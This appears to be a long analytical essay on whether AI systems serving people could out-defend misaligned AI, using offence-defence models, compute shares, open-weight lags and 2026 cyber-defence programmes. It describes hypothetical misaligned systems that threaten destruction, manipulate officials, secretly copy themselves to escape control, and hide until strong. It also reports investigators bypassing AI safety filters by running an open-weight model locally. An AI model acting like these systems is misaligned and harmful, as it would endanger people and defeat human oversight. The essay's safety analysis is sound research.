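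The two did not reach agreement, and Christiano said he had little time to continue. Their exchange suggests that aligned systems and merely controlled ones may not be equally good at strategy-stealing. People can let an aligned system pursue plans they don't understand, but they have to check each plan from a system they distrust. That checking may make their strategy too slow, or not subtle enough, to compete.

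### Keeping a share and staying alive

In a contest with misaligned systems, people might want to keep a proportional share of the future, or to prevent those systems from killing them or taking control of their affairs. Taylor's guarantee covers only the proportional share, and only on average.

If one of the ten systems, drawn at random, gets everything, the contest is a symmetric unit-sum game, and the nine systems that serve humans can together expect 90 per cent of the total. But the misaligned system has a 10 per cent chance of winning, and it might then kill everyone. If a new misaligned system of the same strength appeared each decade and the draw were repeated, people would have only about a 35 per cent chance (0.9 to the power of 10) of getting through ten decades without a misaligned system winning.

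People could also be safe with a very small share. If misaligned systems took 99 per cent of the universe but could never harm anyone on Earth, people might live extremely well on the rest. They would have lost nearly all of the long-run future that Christiano is concerned with, but would still have the protection the sceptic promised.

Taylor's earlier essay separates two related questions. One is whether anyone will be able to use the resources of space at all, which a severe nuclear winter might prevent. The other is how power is divided among those who can. Taylor expected the division of power to make up most of the alignment problem and concentrated on it. Someone who mainly wants to know whether people will survive also has to consider the possibility of disaster.

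Copying an opponent's strategy is often the wrong way to survive. Christiano himself says that a majority doesn't have to rely on strategy-stealing, because it "can simply stop a minority from doing something bad". It could cut off the minority's electricity, seize its computers or shut it down.

Taylor's theorem about minorities helps explain this. In the game with 100 numbers, four outsiders get almost nothing because the other six players coordinate and a majority decides who wins. This is good for people if the six serve them and the outsiders are misaligned. Copying would guarantee the six only half of the total in any contest, but in this one they can get far more by acting together.

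To stop an attack, the human-serving systems must outnumber the largest group that might attack. This assumes that the larger side always wins a fight between two groups of systems, and that the human-serving systems act together, notice any attack in time and face only one hostile group at once.

| How the misaligned systems act | Human-serving systems needed, out of ten |
|---|---|
| All of them combine | 6 |
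| They form two groups as equal as possible | 4 |
| Each acts alone | 2 |

Two human-serving systems can stop any single attacker, so the required share could be as low as 20 per cent. But this works only while the other eight act separately, and they could agree to work together. A second system might also attack while the human-serving ones were busy with the first. For protection that doesn't depend on the others staying divided, human-serving systems still need more than half of the capability in an even contest. The testers reported a range of two to six systems, and only six would be enough.

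## Adjusting the share when the contest is uneven

Six systems out of ten are enough only if one unit of defence stops one unit of attack. Real contests are rarely that even. A good lock can stop a gang of burglars, but one arsonist can destroy a building that took hundreds of people years to build.

### A simple model of attack and defence

The offence multiplier, *m*, is the number of units of defensive capability needed to stop one unit of attacking capability. The idea comes from the study of war. In *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, Glaser and Kaufmann (1998) divide the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. The offence multiplier inverts this ratio, so a higher *m* is worse for defenders.

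Let *D* be the capability share of the human-serving systems, and suppose the misaligned systems hold the rest and attack together. The defenders hold out if *D* is at least *m*(1 − *D*), so they need a share of at least *m*/(1 + *m*). This is only an illustration, because nobody has measured *m* for a conflict between AI systems.

Legal limits and human supervision may also prevent defenders from using a fraction *t* of their capability. They then need a share of at least *m*/(*m* + 1 − *t*).

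| Offence multiplier | Share needed with no loss | With a loss of 20% | With a loss of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 25% | 29% | 40% |
| 1 | 50% | 56% | 67% |
| 3 | 75% | 79% | 86% |
| 9 | 90% | 92% | 95% |

At these shares the two sides are evenly matched, so defenders would want slightly more. In the bottom row, halving the defenders' strength adds only 5 percentage points to the share they need, but it cuts the misaligned share that people can tolerate from 10 per cent to about 5.

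If the misaligned systems attack separately, the defenders need only *m* times the share of the largest one. With ten equal systems, the defenders need 10 per cent at *m* = 1 and 30 per cent at *m* = 3. At *m* = 9 they need 90 per cent, the same as if the misaligned systems had combined. A sceptic who relies on misaligned systems staying divided must therefore also assume that attackers have no great advantage.

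### Why the multiplier changes with the size of the contest

Military planners have a rule of thumb that attackers need three times the defenders' strength to break through a line. That would make *m* one third and the required share only 25 per cent. But the rule applies at the point of attack, which the attacker chooses.

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, model this with a front that an attacker can strike at several points. Suppose there are ten points, the three-to-one rule holds at each, and only one unit of attackers can fight effectively at any one point. A single unit of attackers could strike at any point, so the defenders need a third of a unit at each, or 3.3 units in all. The multiplier is then 3.3 and the required share is 77 per cent.

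If the attackers have ten units, they can send one to each of the ten points, but the defenders can still hold each point with a third of a unit. The defenders need the same 3.3 units as before, so the multiplier falls to one third and the required share to 25 per cent.

Garfinkel and Dafoe find a similar pattern in the search for software flaws. Suppose a program has ten flaws, each side finds one for every unit of effort, and the two sides search independently. The attacker can use any flaw it finds that the defender has not found and fixed. If each side puts in one unit, the attacker can expect 0.9 usable flaws. That number rises to 2.5 if each puts in five units, then falls to 0.9 at nine units and zero at ten.

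AI progress that helps both sides equally might make people less safe for a while and then safer. How long the dangerous period lasts depends partly on how fast programmers add new flaws. Automated tools may shorten that period if they tend to find the same flaws for both sides.

In some contests, the defenders may never gain the advantage. Suppose a ship's interceptors each have an even chance of destroying an incoming missile, and every missile that gets through hits. The crew can expect five hits with ten missiles and ten interceptors, and fifty with a hundred of each. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that the crew could launch enough interceptors to block every path, because the interceptors would get in one another's way.

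A single value of *m* for all conflict between AI systems would therefore mean very little. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) adds that people use "offense-defense balance" to mean several things, including the damage an attack does and how easily a small country can threaten a large one. It recommends asking how AI will shift the balance rather than which side is ahead overall.

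### Strategies that people cannot copy

Christiano lists several ways the strategy-stealing assumption could fail even if developers solved alignment. In each case, a misaligned system can do something that people's systems cannot usefully do in return.

Human bodies are an obvious target for a misaligned system. It could release a pathogen, and the systems acting for people could not retaliate the same way because pathogens don't harm computers. They would have to protect billions of people with vaccines, filtered air and shelters, which might take far more capability than making the pathogen did.

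A misaligned system can also target human opinions. If it persuades the electricity company's directors to support it, their own AI system may faithfully follow their new orders and end up helping the attacker without a fight. People would find it much harder to persuade a misaligned system, since it may understand their reasons and not care.

A system could also threaten to destroy everything. Suppose it demands a third of all resources, and people think it will carry out the threat with probability *p* if they refuse. Giving in leaves them with two thirds, while refusing leaves them with an expected 1 − *p*, so giving in looks better whenever *p* is above one third. The system's size doesn't matter, provided it can do what it threatens. People might do better to commit to refusing every such demand, because giving in once would encourage more of them, but they would have to make the commitment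 believable. Such threats also violate the assumption in Taylor's theorems that the total is fixed.

Recklessness gives a smaller but similar advantage. A hurried experiment might have a 90 per cent chance of doubling a misaligned system's share of the future and a 10 per cent chance of destroying everything. A system with 1 per cent would raise its expected share to 1.8 per cent by going ahead, while people with the other 99 per cent would see theirs fall to about 88 per cent. They couldn't recover the loss by copying the experiment, because that would only add a second risk of destruction.

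Misaligned systems might also coordinate more easily than people do. If a fifth of human-serving capability stays out of a conflict because its owners are arguing, this has the same effect in the model as a 20 per cent loss. The required share in an even contest then rises to about 56 per cent, even if every human-serving system is perfectly aligned.

Finally, people might spend a smaller share of their resources on the future than a misaligned system does. Suppose the system has 1 per cent of all resources and spends all of it on gaining long-run influence, while people spend only a tenth of their 99 per cent. The system then spends 1 of the 10.9 units spent in total, so it gains about 9 per cent of the influence. At these rates, people would need about 91 per cent of all resources to keep half the influence.

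Christiano regarded this as a one-time advantage that wouldn't change how the competition works afterwards. Dai replied that people might still lose much of what the future could be worth. This disagreement matters less for whether people will survive, since people who knew they were under attack would presumably spend more than a tenth. Physical attacks on people and threats of destruction are more serious dangers to survival.

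### Byrnes on out-of-control systems

In *What Does It Take to Defend the World Against Out-of-Control AGIs?* (2022), Byrnes considers a world where some people have powerful AI systems under control and others, through carelessness or error, build one that escapes control. He doubts the first group could protect everyone from the second group's mistake.

His argument depends partly on destruction being easier than prevention. People need food, clean water and a working society, whereas an out-of-control system might need only a world in which it could rebuild, even a ruined one. Defending systems have to keep the world fit for people, so they cannot use many of the attacker's methods. Their owners may also refuse to let them do what an effective defence needs, because it would be illegal or unpopular, or because the owners don't fully trust them.

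If Byrnes is right, *m* could be very large. At *m* = 99, a system with 1 per cent of all capability could match all the others combined. Careful developers would not be enough to prevent this. If a hundred developers each had an independent 1 per cent chance of losing control of such a system in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so is about 63 per cent.

Even if the system still needed people to supply its electricity and chips, that need would protect them only until robots could do the work, or until the system could force enough survivors to do it. The same limits apply to the other ways people could be useful to AI systems.

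### Attack and defence in different domains

Otto and SammyDMartin (2025), in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, ask whether defensive AI systems that do what their users intend could stop a system capable of taking over the world. They judge each domain in which the two might fight separately.

| Domain | Who has the advantage now | What might help defenders | What is uncertain |
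|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Strongly the attacker | Fast detection, vaccines and treatments made in many places | Whether people can detect a pathogen faster than an attacker can make one |
| Computer security | Moderately the attacker | Automatic repairs, mathematical proofs that code is safe, secure hardware | How quickly organisations adopt these defences |
| Mass persuasion | Unclear, perhaps the attacker | Tools that check claims and trace where material came from | Whether true claims tend to win |
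| Persuasion of individuals | Unclear | AI advisers that detect manipulation | Whether AI can overcome strong convictions |
| Physical attack | Depends on the situation | Surveillance, stronger buildings, weapons against drones | Which new weapons appear, and who controls them |
| Control of economic resources | Uncertain | Putting aligned systems into important industries first | How much money a takeover would need |

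The defender has no clear advantage in any of these domains. But Otto and SammyDMartin call their judgements speculative and report no measurements to support them. They also acknowledge that AI helped produce the essay. The table is most useful as a list of places where a large average share could hide a weakness.

Computer security is easier to test than the other domains. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, ran 23 matches between two teams of AI agents. In each 15-minute match, each team defended a vulnerable computer and attacked an identical one. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4, which is now well over a year old.

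| Result | Share of the 46 team attempts |
|---|---|
| The attacker broke in | 28.3% |
| The defender fixed at least one flaw | 54.3% |
| The defender fixed a flaw and kept every service running | 23.9% |
| The defender did both and no attacker got in | 15.2% |

Defenders appear much more successful than attackers if fixing one flaw counts as success. But an attacker can use a different flaw, and a repair that shuts down a hospital's records may cause the harm the attacker wanted. Under the two stricter definitions of success, Balassone and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between attack and defence. The defenders also had full access to their own computer, while the attackers began with only an address. That is realistic in some ways, but it means the results don't measure the difficulty of each job separately from the access each side had.

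*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) explains why attackers may keep an advantage. An attacking agent needs only one route that nobody thought of, while defenders have to secure every route. Defenders would need automatic repairs that are proven to create no new flaws and break nothing else. AI may also give defenders more to protect. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) cites the researcher Andrew Lohn's conclusion that AI will probably make products more numerous and more complex, although it may also help engineers design safer ones.

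### Why one lost domain can decide everything

Otto and SammyDMartin state that the whole defence fails if attackers can win in one domain that is sufficient for a takeover. They call this the "single domain theorem". It is more a consequence of the word "sufficient" than a theorem, but it has an important effect on the required share.

Suppose *m* is 1/3 in physical attack, 1 in computer security and 3 in biology. If defenders can move all their capability to whichever domain comes under attack, they need a 75 per cent share, the figure for biology alone. If they have to prepare for all three domains separately, the multipliers add up to 4.3, so they need 81 per cent. A data centre could switch from checking code to designing vaccines in minutes, but nobody could convert a software company into a vaccine factory in time.

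Suppose that no amount of defence can stop a particular biological attack, perhaps because the pathogen infects nearly everyone before anyone notices it. Human-serving systems with 99 per cent of all capability would still fail if the systems with the other 1 per cent could make and release the pathogen. Strength in computer security would not make up for this, so no overall share below 100 per cent would be enough.

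The usual remedy is several layers of defence. If three independent layers each miss 20 per cent of attacks, only 0.8 per cent get through all three (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). Safety engineers call this the Swiss cheese model, because the holes in one slice rarely line up with those in the next. Adding decisive domains, however, makes defence harder, because defenders must hold all of them. If they have a 90 per cent chance of holding each of three domains, and these chances are independent, they have only a 73 per cent chance of holding all three. So defenders want many layers within each domain and as few decisive domains as possible.

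A decisive domain may not exist. Otto and SammyDMartin admit that nobody knows how strong an AI system would have to be in one domain to take over through it alone, although they think an exceptionally deadly bioweapon might be enough. People can also make a domain less decisive by blocking the steps an attack needs. If companies that make DNA to order refused dangerous requests, a system that knew how to design a pathogen might be unable to get one made. Measures like this could protect people more than a larger share of capability would, and some need no AI.

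### Legal limits on defensive AI

An AI system that serves humans generally has to obey the law, because the people who control it are liable for what it does. A misaligned system can break into computers, steal money and use the money to hire accomplices. Otto and SammyDMartin suggest that the law might therefore prevent LeCun's good AI from stopping the bad AI. They compare five legal forms that defensive systems could take.

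| Legal form | What it could do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Private security company | Defend its clients against clear attacks | Has few powers outside its clients' own computers |
| Police | Act more widely within one country | Must wait for a crime and stop at the border |
| Army | Act against foreign opponents | Usually cannot act against its own citizens, and may start a war |
| Security service | Act in secret at home or abroad | May cause a conflict if others discover it |
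| Sovereign | Do whatever the constitution allows a government to do | Would have to be extremely well aligned |

Suppose an attack on the electricity company comes from rented computers in another country. The company's AI system may block the intruder, but it probably has no right to break into those computers to stop the attack at its source. It has to ask their owner or the police. If the attacking system doubles its computing power every day and permission takes three days, it will have eight times as much computing power by the time the defenders can act.

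Some opponents might not break the law. If a system persuades people to give it power, the police may have no grounds to intervene. An owner may even want the system to take over, believing it would run the world better than people do.

Companies add restrictions of their own. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the July 2026 attack on its computers, it could not get commercial AI models to help. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* quotes the company's explanation that safety filters blocked its requests because they contained large numbers of real attack commands. The title of Forlini's (2026) report in Fortune describes the defence as "stymied" by the filters. The restriction was a real handicap, but the investigators found a way round it. According to SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*, they finished the work with GLM-5.2, a Chinese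 model they could run on their own computers. This also kept the attacker's data and any stolen passwords inside the company.

Governments could give defensive systems more freedom, but Otto and SammyDMartin warn that doing so might itself endanger people. A defensive system that ignored the law could cause such a public backlash that it would have to seize power to continue. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* describes how a laboratory that planned to destroy the world's AI chips to prevent a disaster would have to violate other people's property rights and other countries' borders. Its plan would frighten rival laboratories, which might hurry to build powerful AI first. Legal limits therefore make defenders somewhat less capable, but they also help keep human-serving systems on the same side.

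### What favours defenders

The law also gives defenders advantages. Otto and SammyDMartin mention money, workers, communication channels, public trust and the cooperation of the authorities. The electricity company can openly rent more computers, ask a court to shut down the attacker's, and invite specialists to inspect its equipment. A system that has escaped from its developer must steal or deceive to get similar help, and each theft gives people another chance to notice it.

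If lawful help doubled what defenders could do with each unit of capability, the required share would fall from 75 to 60 per cent at *m* = 3, and from 50 to 33 per cent in an even contest. But a misaligned system that companies have deployed without recognising its aims would have the same lawful access. It could own accounts, run factories and win the trust of officials before it did anything suspicious. Lawful help is therefore a much greater advantage against an escaped system than against a Schemer that people still employ.

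An earlier start may help too. Suppose every system's capability doubles every six months, and the misaligned systems start a year after the human-serving ones. The defenders will have four times as much capability as the misaligned systems, or 80 per cent of the total, which is enough at *m* = 3. They keep that lead as long as both sides grow at the same rate.

*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* argues that a lead may not last. Once many people command AI systems that can improve themselves, the first to attack will probably win by hiding and becoming stronger very quickly. This is a scenario, not a tested model, and it assumes that nobody finds the hidden system in time. But a surprise attack would raise the share that defenders need. If it disabled half of their capability before they could respond, they would need a 67 per cent share in an otherwise even contest.

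Prepared defences reduce that danger. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, a wall along the whole border is much more than twice as good as a wall along half of it, because an attacker can go round the shorter one. They cite the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that German forces avoided in 1940 because France had not extended them along the Belgian border. Defenders who finish early may therefore gain far out of proportion to their extra spending. A software repair is especially easy to extend, since everyone who uses the program can install the same one. But many organisations are slow to install repairs, and attackers will look for those that haven't.

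Defenders' greatest advantage may be the ability to stop a threat while it is small. Even a high multiplier is manageable if people notice the system soon enough. Suppose *m* is 9, and a misaligned system begins with 0.01 per cent of all capability and doubles its share every month. At first, defenders need 0.09 per cent of all capability to stop it. They need about 3 per cent after five months and 92 per cent after ten, which is more than everyone else has left.

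Otto and SammyDMartin illustrate this with an invented system, LogiCore-7, that passes its safety tests and then secretly copies itself onto other companies' computers. Independent monitors notice unusual network traffic and computing use, and people disconnect the system before it can do much harm. The story shows how several layers could work together, but it is not evidence that they would, because its writers decided what the monitors would notice. In the real attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's monitoring took eight days to trigger an alert.

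Misaligned systems might attack too soon, giving people a chance to stop them early. Otto and SammyDMartin expect some to accept a small chance of success rather than be shut down, or to overestimate their own strength. A failed attack would warn people and might persuade governments to act. Karnofsky's patient systems would give no such warning, and ten equally capable systems already in use would not be small threats to begin with. The chance to stop a threat early therefore applies more to a new or escaped system than to one that people already depend on.

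### How the factors compare

Most of the evidence on these factors consists of arguments and simple models rather than measurements.

| Factor | Effect on the required share | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers need only one gap | Raises it | Argument in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*; one experiment by Balassone and colleagues found neither side clearly ahead under strict definitions |
| Both sides gain capability | Raises it, then lowers it if defenders can cover every gap | Models by Garfinkel and Dafoe |
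| Human bodies and opinions are targets | Raises it | Christiano's argument; speculative ratings by Otto and SammyDMartin |
| Attackers threaten destruction or act recklessly | Raises it | Christiano's argument |
| Misaligned systems coordinate more easily | Raises it | Christiano's argument; the July 2026 attack, which mostly involved copies of one model |
| People spend less on the future | Raises the share needed to keep influence, with less effect on survival | Arithmetic from assumed spending |
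| Defenders obey legal limits and supervisors | Raises it | Legal reasoning by Otto and SammyDMartin; the blocked investigation at Hugging Face |
| Defenders cannot hold a decisive domain | Makes every share below 100% too small | Follows from the definition, but nobody knows whether such a domain exists |
| Misaligned systems stay divided | Lowers it, unless the multiplier is very high | The simple model |
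| Defenders have lawful access to money, sites and authorities | Lowers it, mainly against escaped systems | Reasoning by Otto and SammyDMartin |
| Defenders start earlier | Lowers it while the lead lasts | Arithmetic from assumed growth; *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* expects the first attacker to win |
| Defenders prepare in advance | Lowers it, especially once they have covered every gap | Models by Garfinkel and Dafoe; the Maginot Line |
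| Defenders stop a threat while it is small | Lowers it greatly | Arithmetic from assumed growth; slow detection in the July 2026 attack is evidence against relying on it |

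## Measuring who holds the capability today

In an even contest, human-serving systems need more than half of all capability, and an attacker's advantage could raise that to 90 per cent or more. Checking whether they have that share requires measuring capability, which has no agreed unit. Possible measures include each developer's computing power, its lead in months over the next developer, and its best result in a domain that could decide a conflict.

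These measures can give very different results. Suppose the ten systems have equal computing power but are no longer equally capable. Eight serve people and two are misaligned. The eight are two months ahead on general tests, but the misaligned two are much better at breaking into computers. When testers give every system the same 40 software flaws, each of the eight can turn 4 of them into working attacks, while each of the misaligned two can turn 20.

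| Measure | Eight human-serving systems | Two misaligned systems | Human-serving share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 80 units | 20 units | 80% |
| Computing power, adjusted for the two-month lead | 101 units | 20 units | 83% |
| Working attacks, if systems on the same side exploit different flaws | 32 | 40 | 44% |
| Working attacks, if systems on the same side exploit the same flaws | 4 | 20 | 17% |

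The second row assumes that capability doubles every six months, which makes a system with a two-month lead 1.26 times as capable. Nobody has shown that real test scores convert into strength this way.

Extra computing power can make up for less skill by allowing more attempts, but only if the weaker system has some chance of success. A system that succeeds in 1 per cent of attempts has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts.

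Anyone judging the balance of power should therefore start with a particular conflict, such as an attack on the power grid, and ask which skills could decide it. If there are several, it is safest to use the one in which AI systems acting for humans hold the smallest share of the capability.

### Who holds the computing power

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) how much computing power five leading developers were using in December 2025. The estimates are in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same combined peak speed. The last column below shows each developer's share of the total for the five.

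| Developer | Estimate | 90% range | Share of the five's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 19% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 16% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 10% |

None of the five had a majority, and either OpenAI or Google DeepMind could have had the largest share. Their shares of the world total are much smaller, because most AI computing power probably goes to other users, according to Epoch AI. The figures also go out of date quickly. OpenAI roughly quadrupled its computing power in 2025.

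The owners of AI computing power are a different group. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing power from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024.

Who owns the chips matters in a conflict because the owner can cut off a developer that rents them. If the developer's systems went wrong, the owner might be able to stop them, so it could be reasonable to count the chips as a defence. But the owner could not use the chips to defend anything else unless it also had a capable model to run on them.

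### How far behind the followers are

The best evidence about leads compares closed models, which people can use only through their developers, with open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. Researchers usually take a new open-weight model's score and look up when a closed model first reached it. If the open-weight model comes out in August and a closed model first reached that score in March, the lag is five months.

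| Estimate | Capability | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| AISI, models from January to September 2025 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |

The October 2026 figure, in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, is for GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that an older model, GLM-5.2, was four months behind on short tasks and almost seven months behind on long simulated attacks. The October figure doesn't necessarily mean that the gap has widened since July, because the models and tests were different.

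The difference in ability can also be large even when the lag is only a few months. In *How far behind is open-source AI?* (June 2026), yaroslavvb calculated that GLM-5.2, which scored 51 on a general index, matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. But the best closed model had already reached 60. The lag measures how long ago the leaders were at the follower's present level, and they may have improved unusually fast since then.

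The leading closed developers are much closer to one another. In the data behind its May estimate, Epoch AI scored models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta between 155 and 159, with overlapping margins of error, while the average gap between open and closed models was 8 points. A judge could say with some confidence that the closed developers were ahead of the open-weight ones, but not which closed developer led or by how many months.

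### Results in a domain that could be decisive

In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before the planned release of its weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn flaws in part of the Chrome browser into attacks. GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent.

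That score gives credit for partial progress. Across 41 tasks, Kimi K3 never reached the last and most serious step, which was running any code it chose on the target. The strongest models reached it in 20 tasks on average. If only completed attacks count, Kimi K3's share of this skill is zero.

It did better in a simulated attack on a company's network. It reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. But it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, so it could well succeed again if it kept trying. The simulation had no active defenders, and real defenders might notice the failed attempts.

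Even "cybersecurity" is too broad to measure as a single capability. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known flaws, but trailed both on ExploitBench. A defender who can repair a flaw may only need to find it, while an attacker also has to exploit it.

### Early access for cyber defenders

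Some developers have tried to use their lead in cybersecurity for defense. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and launched Project Glasswing to help secure critical software with the model (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*). Anthropic did not release the model to the public because it did not think any company had strong enough safeguards against misuse.

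Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by late May. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. One bank used the model to help stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million. The Cloud Security Alliance reports that the project later added about 150 organisations in over 15 countries. By October, the project had verified at least 129,000 flaws, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026), and Anthropic was giving more vetted security teams access with fewer safeguards.

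OpenAI's Daybreak programme mostly gives defenders fewer restrictions rather than an earlier start. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) describes two levels of access for approved people and organisations. One removes the filters around general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol. The other provides GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse fewer security requests. In OpenAI's own test, GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95 per cent of advanced requests, compared with 1.5 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. A defender without approval may therefore be unable to use most of the relevant capability, even with a subscription to a very strong model.

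OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two flaws in Chrome that an attacker could combine, and Google fixed the one that OpenAI describes in detail. OpenAI also found over 400 flaws in a popular operating system and was still working to disclose and repair them in August. More than 30 open-source projects, including Python and cURL, have joined a related effort to help their maintainers fix the flaws that AI systems find, according to ITPro.

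Z.ai gave defenders a much shorter head start, letting selected security partners use GLM-5.3 for two weeks before the planned release of its weights.

How long the defenders' lead lasted depends on which rival they were trying to stay ahead of. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and AISI counts both among the largest jumps in cyber capability it has seen. Kimi K3 completed AISI's simulated network attack about three and a half months after the Mythos announcement, although only once. Epoch AI's October estimate suggests that closed models' broader lead over open-weight ones lasts six or seven months.

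### Whether finding flaws sooner meant repairing them sooner

Companies that owned the affected code generally fixed it quickly. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security flaws in April 2026, about as many as in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits both better models and better techniques for using them, so access to the models alone might not have been enough. Microsoft had issued more than 5,100 security fixes in 2026 by mid-November, compared with about 100 a month in 2025, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026).

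Open-source projects, which often depend on volunteers, did much worse. The table combines the Cloud Security Alliance's figures for May with the count that Anthropic (2026) published in November.

| Open-source flaws found by Anthropic's models | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Confirmed as repaired | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reports repaired | 6% | 12% |
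| Reports without a confirmed repair | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reports with a confirmed repair doubled, but the number without one tripled. Anthropic blames a shortage of people to check reports and to write and install repairs. Some maintainers asked it to slow down.

Not every report needs a repair. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports directly to maintainers and warns that these may include false alarms. VulnCheck, a company that sells security data, says in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) that the cURL project rejected 19 of 34 published reports. VulnCheck also found only 217 repairs in Anthropic's detailed public ledger, well below the 629 on Anthropic's summary page. The number of repairs is therefore uncertain, but by either count most reports have no recorded repair.

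The severity ratings are doubtful too. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) compared ratings for flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had assessed. Claude rated 91.5 per cent of them as serious, but the maintainers agreed for only 51.3 per cent. Garrity also found 18 flaws that were already repaired when Anthropic reported them. The developers of OpenSSH, a widely used login program, have also seen different researchers rediscover flaws that AI tools had already found. If attackers rediscover them too, a defender who finds a flaw but doesn't repair it may soon lose the advantage.

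A software patch protects only those who install it, and publishing it can help attackers find the flaw. Anthropic found that its models could turn recent patches into working attacks, and Epoch AI found in October that GLM-5.3 could sometimes do this before users received the update. Criminals may already be doing the same. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) reports that Google found at least one operation in which an AI agent turned a new patch into an attack without human help. Canonical, which makes the Ubuntu operating system, now lets paying customers install AI-written patches before its engineers finish testing them, which shortens the delay but leaves more of the testing to customers.

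Many unrepaired flaws will never matter. According to Hackaday, the US government's list of flaws that attackers have used includes only about 200 of the roughly 95,000 that researchers catalogued in 2026. But a capable attacker may need only one flaw in the right place. Finding flaws sooner clearly helped companies with their own code and enough staff, but there is no sign yet that it helped with most of the open-source flaws.

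### What Karnofsky's longer lead would have to buy

Karnofsky (2022), in *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?*, imagines a cautious company, Magma, that expects within a year to build AI powerful enough to transform the world. Magma has between six months and two years to prepare before anyone else is likely to deploy something similar. It might cause a catastrophe by deploying a misaligned system, but if it does nothing, a less careful company may cause one instead.

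Magma first needs time to make its own systems safe enough to use. It has to train them to be honest and to accept correction, test whether this has worked, and close security holes they might escape through. Karnofsky assumes that ordinary training would produce systems that try to overpower people, and that a badly designed test could teach them to hide that aim.

Magma has to use the remaining time to make the rest of the world safer. Its systems could repair other organisations' software, help governments watch for dangerous AI systems, and compete with misaligned systems for money and influence. They could also help governments agree on limits and check that others keep to them. They could speed up alignment research, which Magma could share with its rivals. If the tests showed that AI systems were dangerous, Magma could use the evidence to argue for slowing development everywhere.

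Karnofsky considers it crucial that Magma's safe systems, together with the people and resources behind its safety effort, are at least as powerful as all the less safe systems that others might deploy. He calls this a moving target because rivals keep improving, so Magma may have to repeat the whole process with each new generation of systems.

Suppose Magma needs four months to make its systems trustworthy, three to find the most dangerous flaws in other people's software, and six to get repairs written and installed. Doing these one at a time would take 13 months. With a six-month lead, Magma would still be looking for flaws when its rivals caught up. With a two-year lead, it would have 11 months left for everything else.

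Closed developers' lead over open-weight models is now near or below the bottom of Karnofsky's range, and their leads over one another are probably shorter. The software industry usually allows up to 90 days for a repair and then about 45 days for users to install it. That alone could take four and a half months, longer than the average general lead Epoch AI measured in May.

### Owning capability does not mean serving people

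A developer with a misaligned system could lead on all of these measures. In the ten-system example, the 80 per cent share of computing power counts as human-serving only because we assumed all eight systems serve people, which testers would have to check separately.

Open-weight models are even harder to assign to a side, because attackers and defenders can run copies of the same model. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the July attack, but a criminal could download it too. A critic quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* argues that attackers gain more from these models, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't.

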